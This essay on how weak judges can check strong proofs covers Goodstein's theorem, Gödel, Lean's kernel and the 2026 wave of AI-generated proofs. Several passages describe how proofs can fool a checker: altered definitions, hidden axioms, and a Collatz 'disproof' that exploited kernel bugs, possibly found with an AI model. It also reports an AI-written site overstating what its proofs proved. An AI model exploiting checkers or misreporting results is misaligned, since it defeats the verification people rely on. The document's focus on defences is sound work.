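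Kirby and Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. It can prove this for any particular sequence, since a run that reaches 0 is just a long calculation. But whenever Peano arithmetic proves that a computation always finishes, the running time grows no faster than one of a known series of functions, and the lengths of Goodstein sequences outgrow all of them. Cichon (1983) later gave a shorter proof, based on known results about such functions, in *A short proof of two recently discovered independence results*.

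The judge has the concepts to state the theorem. Unlike the child in Fodor's argument, she has the word "all", and she can even represent the ordinals in the proof as whole-number codes. She can confirm that each term has an ordinal and that each step lowers it, but she can't prove that such a descent always ends. Splitting that claim into smaller steps won't help, because if she could prove all the steps, and that together they imply the claim, she would have proved Goodstein's theorem in Peano arithmetic.

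Weaker versions of Peano arithmetic fail earlier. They allow induction only for statements with a limited number of alternating layers of "there is" and "for every". Suppose a sequence can start in any base n. Kirby and Paris found that a theory with one layer can prove that the sequence ends for all starting numbers up to any fixed number of digits in that base, such as three, but not for all starting numbers of up to n digits. A theory with two layers can prove it for those, but not for all starting numbers below n^(n^n). Each further layer extends the proof to a taller tower of exponents. Full Peano arithmetic can prove it for a tower of any fixed height, but not for all heights at once.

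The judge can also approach the theorem through debate. As in the debate about primes, Bob can name a starting number, and Alice must then give the step at which its sequence reaches 0. If he names 3, the judge can run the sequence herself. If he names 4, the debaters could look for a mistake by repeatedly halving the calculation, but that would take about 400 million rounds. If he names 5, Alice is right that the sequence reaches 0, but she can't show it under these rules because she can't write down the number of steps in ordinary digits. Even the number of digits would be too long to write out.

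### Proofs too long to use

Even when the judge's theory is strong enough to prove a claim, the proof may be too long for anyone to use. Consider this statement:

"This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols."

A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the statement had a proof with fewer than a googolplex symbols, Peano arithmetic could prove the statement, and could also prove it false by exhibiting that proof. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true. Anyone who may assume that consistency can turn this argument into a short formal proof. Peano arithmetic alone can prove the statement by listing every string with fewer than a googolplex symbols and checking that none of them is a proof of it. But by the same argument, any proof in Peano arithmetic alone must have at least a googolplex symbols.

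Kurt Gödel announced a general result of this kind in 1936. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, states it for a series of theories that starts with Peano arithmetic. The next theory also covers sets of numbers, the one after that covers sets of such sets, and so on. For any rule a computer could follow to turn one length into a much greater one, such as squaring it a million times, some theorem of the lower theory has a much shorter proof in the next theory. Even if the rule is applied to the length of that shorter proof, the result is less than the length of any proof of the theorem in the lower theory.

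Gödel never published a proof. Other logicians proved the result for length measured in symbols, and Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's own version, which measures length in steps. He also showed that for some families of statements, a fixed number of steps is enough to prove every member in the higher theory, but no fixed number is enough in the lower one.

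Debate can't make such a proof manageable either, because cutting a googolplex of steps to one by repeated halving would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ rounds, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary arguments become this long in a weaker theory, and the googolplex statement is plainly artificial. Harvey Friedman found more natural examples. One concerns a list of branching diagrams, called trees, in which the first tree has at most 11 points, the second at most 12, and so on. If the list is long enough, one of the trees must fit inside a later one. Peano arithmetic can prove that some length is enough, but the length of its shortest proof is at least a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below. The same statement has a short proof in the next theory on Gödel's ladder.

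### Why a weak theory can't vouch for a stronger one

The judge could avoid all this by adopting the reasoner's theory, but she would first want to know that it was safe. It should at least be *consistent*, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial. The standard rules of logic allow anyone to derive any statement from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory would prove every false claim.

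By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. It follows that Peano arithmetic can't prove that ZFC is consistent. ZFC can prove everything that Peano arithmetic can, so any contradiction in Peano arithmetic would also appear in ZFC. If Peano arithmetic proved ZFC consistent, it would therefore also prove itself consistent, and only an inconsistent theory can do that.

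A weak theory can sometimes show that a stronger one carries no more risk of contradiction than a theory the judge already accepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, Gödel proved in the 1930s that two disputed principles, the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, are consistent with the other axioms of set theory. His method turns any contradiction derived with the two principles into one derived from the other axioms alone. A judge who trusts those axioms can check the method and then let the reasoner use both principles without adding any risk of contradiction.

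In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent. His proof uses only methods weaker than Peano arithmetic, except for the principle that every descending sequence of the ordinals that appear in Goodstein's theorem ends. This is the principle the judge couldn't establish before. Gentzen therefore reduced doubt about the whole theory to doubt about one principle, but he couldn't remove that doubt by weaker means.

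According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel's theorem concerns what can be derived inside a formal theory, and it doesn't rule out a convincing argument for the theory's consistency from outside. Most people who understand the axioms of Peano arithmetic think the axioms are true of the whole numbers, which would make them consistent, because true statements can't contradict each other.

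### How far the comparison with stages goes

In the lectures published as *Genetic Epistemology*, Piaget (1968) proposed that the structures of thought children develop correspond to structures that logicians can formalise. But he thought formalisation could never explain knowledge by itself, partly because, as Gödel showed, a consistent system that contains arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Vercruysse (2017), in *De Goethe à Piaget*, connects Gödel's theorem with Piaget's image of knowledge as a widening spiral. Burman (2016), in *Constructive History*, argues that Piaget's use of Gödel moved over time towards a "neo-Gödelian" hierarchy of levels.

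Gödel proved his theorem about formal theories, and nobody has shown that a child at a given stage reasons as if from a fixed list of axioms. People make mistakes, contradict themselves and change their assumptions. A student who has learned only elementary arithmetic may follow the ordinal proof and accept its new principle after an afternoon's explanation, while children take years to move between stages. The comparison between stages and theories is still attractive because each stronger theory contains the weaker one and settles questions that the weaker one left open.

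Stages are also supposed to come in one fixed order, but a theory can have incompatible extensions. If a consistent theory can neither prove nor refute a statement, logicians can add either the statement or its denial, and the resulting theory will be consistent. Piaget's scheme has no corresponding choice between two incompatible formal-operational stages.

Goodstein's theorem refutes the broadest version of the case for splitting. Its proof is sound and short enough to explain in a few minutes, but nobody can divide it into steps that a judge restricted to Peano arithmetic could prove. Psychologists would have to determine whether people at different stages ever differ in this way.

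### Checking a proof and trusting its axioms

Suppose the reasoner writes out the proof of Goodstein's theorem in ZFC, and the judge checks every line. She only has to recognise axioms and apply rules, so a much weaker theory than the reasoner's is enough. Proof assistants rely on this when they leave the checking to a small program called a kernel. The judge now knows that ZFC proves that every Goodstein sequence ends, but to conclude that every sequence does end, she also has to trust the axioms. She is like someone who checks a calculation against the distributive law without knowing why the law is true.

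Gödel made a similar exception for axioms in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, which Buss reproduces. He imagined a machine that could quickly find out whether a formula had a proof of a given length. He wrote that it could replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, "except for the setting up of axioms".

One reply is that the judge can come to trust axioms by checking their consequences, as physicists do with a theory. Mathematicians have worked with ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and its results agree with whatever they can calculate independently. The judge can also compare ZFC's results with her own proofs in Peano arithmetic. This is real evidence, but not conclusive. Gottlob Frege's axioms for arithmetic seemed sound to him until 1902, when Bertrand Russell pointed out in a letter a contradiction that takes only a few lines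 to derive.

For some claims, the judge can trust a ZFC proof knowing only that ZFC is consistent. Suppose ZFC proved Alice's false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime. Bob's counterexample can also be proved in ZFC by calculation, so ZFC would be inconsistent. The same is true of any false claim that every number passes some test a computer can carry out, because ZFC can prove that some number fails the test. So if ZFC is consistent, every claim of this kind that it proves is true, even if some of its axioms about infinite sets are not.

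Goodstein's theorem asserts that for every starting number *there is* a step at which the sequence reaches 0, so it isn't a claim of this kind. A consistent theory can prove false claims that something exists. Suppose we add to Peano arithmetic the axiom "Peano arithmetic proves that 0 = 1". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the new axiom is false, but by Gödel's second theorem adding it creates no contradiction. Every calculation the new theory proves is correct, and so is every claim it proves that all numbers pass some computable test. The judge could check these consequences for ever without finding a mistake. She could expose the axiom by asking to see the proof that 0 = 1, which nobody could give her, but if she always insisted on a written example, she would also reject Alice's true claim about the sequence that starts from 5.

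A good record is therefore weaker evidence when the reasoner chose the axioms and may want to mislead. The judge is safer if she settles the axioms before the argument begins, just as the prover in Freivalds's test has to commit to a product before the judge tosses her coins. Some truths about whole numbers will then be unprovable if her axioms are consistent and include basic arithmetic. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, this is true of any such list that she could check mechanically.

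## How a machine checks a proof it cannot understand

Once a judge has settled the axioms, she can leave the checking to a machine. Mathematicians increasingly do this with *proof assistants*, programs that test every inference in a proof against fixed rules. Such a program is a very weak judge, because it doesn't understand the theorem at all, yet it can be more reliable than an expert at checking whether a proof is valid.

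### A proof as a list of lines

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined exactly what counts as a proof. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates his definition. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements by a single rule. The rule is that if one earlier statement is A and another is "A implies B", the new statement may be B. The last statement is the theorem.

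Suppose line 12 of a proof is "51 is divisible by 3" and line 30 is "if 51 is divisible by 3, then 51 is not prime". Line 31 may then be "51 is not prime". To check line 31, a program looks for two earlier lines of the form "A" and "if A, then 51 is not prime". It doesn't need to know what a prime is. It checks every line of every proof in the same way, so a more sophisticated theorem doesn't need a more sophisticated checker, though its proof may be longer and take more time to check. Whoever wrote the proof has already done the difficult part, which was choosing the lines.

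Mathematicians hardly ever write out every step of a proof. In one common set of axioms, even "p implies p" takes five lines to prove. Nesterov knows of nobody who has tried to submit an article written strictly in Hilbert's system. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues describe a striking difference between how mathematicians define proof and how they use it. A published proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in, so checking it takes some of the same training as writing it. *Formalisation* restores the missing steps by writing a statement and its proof in a language exact enough for a machine to check.

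### From tactics to the kernel

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a proof assistant called Lean for their machine-checked results. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to Lean's manual, he wanted to combine a small *kernel*, the program that checks the inferences, with automatic tools that make proofs easier to write.

The user first states a theorem in Lean, which is also a programming language. She then gives commands called *tactics*, which break a goal into smaller goals or prove it. The tactics build a *proof term*, the complete formal proof, which the kernel checks.

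The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* gives a tiny example, the theorem that if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true. The first tactic splits the goal "q and p" into two goals, q and p. The second settles q with the right half of what the user already has, and the third settles p with the left half. The resulting proof term is

fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩

This small function takes a pair, a proof of p and a proof of q, and returns them in the opposite order. Lean treats each statement as a type of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. It therefore checks the proof by confirming that the function returns the right type of object. Proof terms are nested expressions instead of numbered lines, but each part still has to fit a fixed rule.

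Other tactics are far more elaborate, and some search for a whole proof by themselves. If a faulty tactic produces an invalid term, the kernel rejects it, so bugs in tactics don't threaten the soundness of the system, according to Lean's manual. The kernel applies the same check whether the proof comes from a student, a famous mathematician or an AI system trying to deceive its users. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes AI systems that write proofs about cryptographic software, and concludes that their output can't compromise soundness because the kernel checks all of it.

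A kernel also avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments, because it checks every step and doesn't depend on an opponent to find the flawed one. Checking every step is practical because each check takes little computation. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one new kernel checks Mathlib, a library of about 2.5 million lines of formal mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

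In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman describes Lean as a mechanised version of the sceptic who doubts every claim until the argument compels belief. He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't convinced himself by studying them. This authority is unusual because anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check.

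### Proving that 0 + n = n

A short proof by induction shows how much a judge can confirm just by comparing symbols. Formal arithmetic writes S(n) for the number after n, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition:

- Rule 1: a + 0 = a
- Rule 2: a + S(b) = S(a + b)

Rule 1 immediately gives n + 0 = n. It doesn't cover 0 + n, which therefore needs a proof.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
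|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Rule 1, with 0 for a |
| 2 | 0 + k = k | Assumption, for some number k |
| 3 | 0 + S(k) = S(0 + k) | Rule 2, with 0 for a and k for b |
| 4 | 0 + S(k) = S(k) | Line 3, after replacing 0 + k with k as line 2 allows |
| 5 | If 0 + k = k, then 0 + S(k) = S(k) | Lines 2 to 4 |
| 6 | 0 + n = n for every n | Induction, from lines 1 and 5 |

Suppose the judge knows no arithmetic and can only match symbols. She checks line 1 by writing 0 in place of a in rule 1, and checks line 3 the same way. For line 4, she replaces "0 + k" with "k" on the right side of line 3. If a dishonest author had written 0 + S(k) = k instead, she would see that the replacement doesn't produce that equation. Line 5 combines the assumption in line 2 and the result in line 4 into one "if-then" statement, and she confirms that the proof assumed nothing else about k.

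For line 6, she takes the pattern "0 + _ = _" and fills both blanks with the same symbol. Using 0 gives her line 1, and using k and then S(k) gives her the two halves of line 5. The induction rule then allows her to put n in the blanks and add "for every n".

The judge has now confirmed a fact about infinitely many numbers by checking six lines. Lines 1 to 5 establish only that 0 has the property and that if any number has it, the next one does too. The conclusion that every number has it follows by the induction rule, which she takes as given.

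Without that rule, she could still prove 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on, but not the general statement. Adding two objects, α and β, to the whole numbers shows why. Each is its own successor, anything plus α is β, and anything plus β is α. Both rules for addition still hold, but 0 + α is β rather than α. Induction fails in this system because 0 has the property 0 + x = x, and the successor of every object with the property has it too, yet α lacks it. When the judge accepts the induction rule, she accepts in effect that the whole numbers include no such objects, which she could not have learned from the six lines.

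Lean's kernel generates the induction rule from the user's declaration that every whole number is either 0 or the successor of another whole number. It does the same for other types of object that users define in this way.

### What an accepted proof can still get wrong

Lean's manual tells users to distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The kernel checks only whether the proof is valid, so an accepted theorem may still be the wrong one if someone mistranslated the statement, chose bad definitions or added an axiom.

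According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement required a, b and c to be positive whole numbers smaller than 1, it would be trivially true because no such numbers exist, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

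A dishonest author can deliberately make a formal statement look like a different one. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", or redefine the whole numbers so that a theorem only looks like Fermat's. *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, published by Sonny on a small personal site, presents seven short Lean files that all compile. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another calls 1 a prime number. Three of the files rely on altered definitions or types, and these pass every automatic check, including a second kernel, because each does prove its statement. Only a person who reads the definitions will notice that the statement is not about the usual numbers.

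Tricks with axioms are easier to catch. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry", which lets a user leave a proof unfinished. Lean displays two blue check marks beside a finished theorem even if it depends on an earlier theorem that uses "sorry". But Lean records each use of "sorry" as an axiom, and the user can list the axioms behind any theorem with one command. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms. One treats statements that imply each other as equal, another allows a choice from any collection that isn't empty, and the third lets users treat related objects as one. If the list includes any other axiom, the theorem can be trusted only as far as that axiom can.

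In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits showed why the list of axioms matters. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a picture of a very short fake proof with both blue check marks. The proof exploited a fault in a function that splits strings of text, not in the kernel. It needed an extra axiom, which appears as soon as somebody asks for the list.

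### Four questions about a Lean proof

On 12 November 2026 the Xena Project, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set up to introduce Lean to other mathematicians, published four questions to ask before believing that a proof "is checked in Lean". The occasion was OpenAI's release in October of 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reproduces the full list:

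1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

A Lean expert can usually answer the first question quickly, but not always. In about 38 of the OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more. In other cases, the definitions are too long to check quickly. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the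 Xena post, its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

The author thinks the best evidence for the correctness of Axiom's statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for a classification, because leaving out or misdefining one of the groups would probably make the statement false. The argument would be poor for a theorem that a wrong definition could make easier to prove.

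Much of the human work is now checking that formal statements match the claims in ordinary language. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* describes the assessment of an OpenAI result in physics as mainly this kind of check. Even when the statements match, the code and the paper may contain different arguments. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the paper published with it.

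Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 descriptions on the site overstated what the files proved. The models made this comparison themselves, so the exact number is uncertain, but the errors were in the descriptions, which no kernel checks.

The second question is easy to answer for small projects, but Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The Xena post describes an attempt to compile it that ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling a stranger's Lean code is also risky because it can run any command, including one that deletes files. It is safer to compile it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment from which a program can't affect the rest of the computer.

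A proof can also add axioms or try to change what the statement means while the code compiles. Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A trusted person first writes the theorem in a separate "challenge" file. Comparator compiles the proof in a sandbox, checks it with the kernel, and confirms that it proves the theorem in the challenge file. The user also lists the permitted axioms, as Lean's installation guide explains. Whoever wrote the proof therefore controls neither the theorem nor the permitted axioms. The trusted person can still make a mistake when writing the challenge, which the manual lists as a remaining risk.

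### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The fourth question became urgent in July 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. The disproof contained no "sorry", and Lean's official kernel accepted it.

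De Moura explained the bug in a post-mortem on 1 August, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The fault was in how the kernel handles one kind of user-defined type, for which it builds an auxiliary copy of the definition. If the original had a parameter that its contents never used, the copy left the parameter out, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. Someone could put a badly formed expression there and derive a contradiction, and from that any statement. They had to send the definition directly to the kernel, because Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the expression.

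Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July 2026, and the developers had a fix an hour after he reported it. De Moura stressed that the mistake was in the program, not in the logic it implements. But for a user with an older version, the kernel's acceptance did not guarantee that a malicious author's proof was valid. According to Lean's release note of the same day, a proof that exploited the bug could get past comparator as well.

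The usual safeguard is to recheck the proof with another kernel. The rules are fixed and public, so other programmers can write their own kernels, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the common argument that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Kumar's disproof had also passed nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda checked the place that the official kernel had missed, but a recent version had an unrelated bug, which the expression in the disproof also exploited. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before the Lean report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

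De Moura concluded that rechecking still works, since a false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. Rechecking does help, but it protects less when an author is dishonest or the programs share faults. If two kernels each accept 1 bogus proof in 1,000 and their faults are unrelated, both will accept only 1 in a million bogus proofs that arrive at random. A dishonest author can instead keep searching for one that passes both. The faults may also be related. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its programmer had carried that part over.

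Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 describe two more bugs, one that nanoda also had and one that nanoda caught. Someone at OpenAI had found the second with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two false proofs from it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had such bugs too. AI systems have made these bugs much easier to look for, which helps both developers and attackers.

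By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a single command that runs them all. One of them, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean to have a proof that it is consistent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that a form of set theory is consistent. After Gödel, some such assumption was expected. The software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could still have a fault, so there is also a version in the programming language Rust, which doesn't share that software. De Moura warns that the current way of running outside kernels can't handle the largest projects, one of which now exceeds 50 million lines.

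### Software, and whether a policy is fair

Software falls between mathematics and ordinary argument because programs are exact but people's expectations of them often aren't. *Formal verification* means proving that a program meets a written specification, which is easy to write for some programs. A Lean presentation from June 2026 gives the example of file compression, where the specification is that compressing any data and then decompressing the result returns the original data.

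A program could satisfy this specification without compressing anything. If compressing and decompressing both return the data unchanged, the theorem is true and a kernel will accept the proof. The program would be useless, but the specification doesn't require files to become smaller. It also covers only files that the program itself compressed, not damaged files or files made by an attacker.

Testing found two bugs in a real program of this kind, both in places its proofs didn't cover. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes the program, lean-zip, a compression tool that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. A tester then ran it 105 million times. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that the tester found no memory errors in the program's own code. One of the two bugs was in a part nobody had written a specification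 for, and it let an attacker make the program stop working. The other was in the underlying software that every compiled Lean program needs to run.

Some evidence suggests that knowing the right rule is a large part of the difficulty. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. When the model tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct, it found all 21 bugs if researchers told it the rule, but only 8 if it had to work out the rule from the code. When it reviewed the code instead, it found 20 with the rule and 11 without. The proofs were not kernel-checked, and being told the rule also told the model roughly where to look. Still, the model was much better at finding where code broke a rule than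 at identifying the rule.

Cryptography is close to mathematics because specialists have already written down exactly what much of its software should compute. Law is further from mathematics, but parts of it are exact enough for formal verification. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that researchers in France have used this method to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. A proof could show that such a program calculates benefits as the rules require, but not that the rules are fair.

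Suppose 100 people in each of two districts apply for a grant, and a program gives it to everyone whose income is below a limit. Fifty people qualify in the first district and 20 in the second. A kernel could confirm that the program treats any two applicants with the same income alike, and that applicants in the first district succeed two and a half times as often. One official calls the policy fair because it treats equal incomes equally. Another calls it unfair because rents are much higher in the second district, so people just above the limit there are worse off than people just below it in the first. They can agree on every theorem about the program and still disagree about the policy. Each could write a formal definition of "fair" that supports their view, and the kernel would accept both the proof that the policy meets the first definition and the proof that it fails the second.

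Formalising an argument for a policy could still help a judge, because its author would have to list every premise. One premise might be a forecast of how many people will stop working if they receive the grant. The kernel could confirm that the conclusion follows from the forecast. A judge who knows the district might see that the forecast is wrong, even if she couldn't follow any of the proof.

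## Proofs accepted before anyone understood them

Long before AI systems wrote proofs, mathematicians had to decide whether to believe proofs that nobody could check by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. They showed that if some maps needed five colours, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then took over 1,000 hours to rule out all of these arrangements, by showing that any map that contained one and needed five colours could be reduced to a smaller map that also needed five.

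Nobody could repeat the computer's part of the original proof of the four color theorem by hand, and the written part ran to hundreds of pages of text and diagrams. In 1997 four mathematicians led by Neil Robertson published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had verified all of the original written part either. Georges Gonthier settled the matter in 2005 with a formal version of the simpler proof, including the computation, which the proof assistant Coq verified.

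The Kepler conjecture is that no way of stacking equal balls fills a larger share of a space than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with hundreds of pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data. *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not check all the calculations. Hales then led a project to formalise the proof. The project finished in 2014 and removed the remaining doubt.

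Neither formalisation explained why its theorem is true. In an interview covered by HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the four-colour theorem still has no conceptually clear proof. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes how Peter Scholze asked volunteers in 2020 to formalise one of his proofs because nobody else knew the field well enough to check it. Half a year later, they confirmed that the argument held up. Scholze understood his own proof and lacked only a second opinion, but there may be nobody who understands a proof by an AI system.

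### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI's models took an average of three hours per result in the release of 6 October 2026, according to Proofs and Prompts. The 722 papers name only "OpenAI" as author, and sources differ on how much they settle. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) write in *The Industrialization of Noise* that OpenAI claims to have fully or partly solved 372 open problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results, and Roberts puts the number at "more than 350" in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*.

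The figures for Lean code vary too. The Xena Project estimates that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, which would be around 325 papers, but it also gives a figure of 290 theorems with code. DeMillo and Lipton write that OpenAI described 162 papers as machine-verified. These counts probably measure different things, since the code that comes with a paper may prove only part of it.

Three papers, none with Lean code, have been retracted because of a sign error. A wrong sign is a small, local mistake that a kernel would catch but a reader with 722 papers to get through could easily miss.

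The result that impressed mathematicians most concerns the *Riemann zeta function*. For large enough s, its value is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The points where the function equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from some that are well understood, have a real part of exactly ½. The *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* is weaker and requires only that their real parts never exceed some fixed number below 1. In *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, kwnorton explains that one OpenAI manuscript puts this bound at 7/8. Since these zeros are symmetrical, their real parts would then all lie between 1/8 and 7/8. A second manuscript, which people had edited for readability, gives a weaker bound of 11/12.

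Number theorists soon began to work through the argument. One of them, Alexander Dunn, said in October that he believed the 11/12 version was correct. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that his colleague Maksym Radziwiłł called the papers horribly written and, within weeks, summarised a 49-page argument in half a page.

Half a page is hardly enough for a proof that a beginner could check. Radziwiłł and Dunn had developed some of the techniques the proof uses, so Radziwiłł could presumably refer in a phrase to something a newcomer would need months to learn. But if the report is right, the 49 pages contained an idea that could be stated briefly, and an expert could recover it without help from whoever or whatever had it first.

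### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version. He published a four-page statement and 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, but no paper. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, they began in earnest on 6 October and made the decisive breakthrough on 15 November. Alpöge set the direction, but he says that Claude was far ahead of him by the end and that the proof relies on methods he doesn't fully understand.

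He also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 23 November he said he had been joking about the page count. He gave no other figure and did not withdraw the proof. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes his description of the code: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities express "full confidence" that the proof is correct and answer the Xena Project's four questions in turn. It was unusually easy to settle whether the formal statement matched the informal one, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that number theorists and Lean experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* about 20 months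 before the announcement, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust the statement to suit their argument.

To rule out a proof of a similar but different statement, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same raw proof, which several kernels written in different programming languages accepted. The raw proof contained no executable code that could have interfered with the kernels.

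Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran his own checks. One kernel accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, and another in just over three minutes. A third reached its computation limit on five files but accepted them after he raised the limit. He found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. He also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This test helps check whether the formal statement means what it should, because a faulty definition of the zeta function would probably have broken some of the equivalences.

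One equivalent needs no complex numbers at all. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when every whole number n passes a certain test. Let H be 1 + ½ + ⅓ and so on up to 1/n. The numbers that divide n must add up to no more than

H + eᴴ × ln H

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the limit is about 28.32. A judge with a calculator can therefore see what the hypothesis implies about any particular number, even if she has never heard of the zeta function. She can trust the proof as long as the axioms are consistent, as with Alice's claim about n² + n + 41, but she would still have no idea why the sum stays within the limit for every number.

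According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if every checking program had an unnoticed bug. (The axioms could also be inconsistent, but that would undermine much of mathematics.) The case is an easier test of machine checking than its fame suggests, because mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades and had no reason to doubt the conclusion. When Lean's kernel accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July, people were surprised by the result, looked for a bug, and found one within three days. A faulty proof of something true would attract much less suspicion.

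Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. It was presented as a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis made without any use of AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had spent months examining it, but an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed. thezvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself considers the manuscript far from ready. At the end of November, mathematicians could therefore trust the proof Alpöge had announced without being able to read it, while Masullo's was readable but not yet reliable enough to trust.

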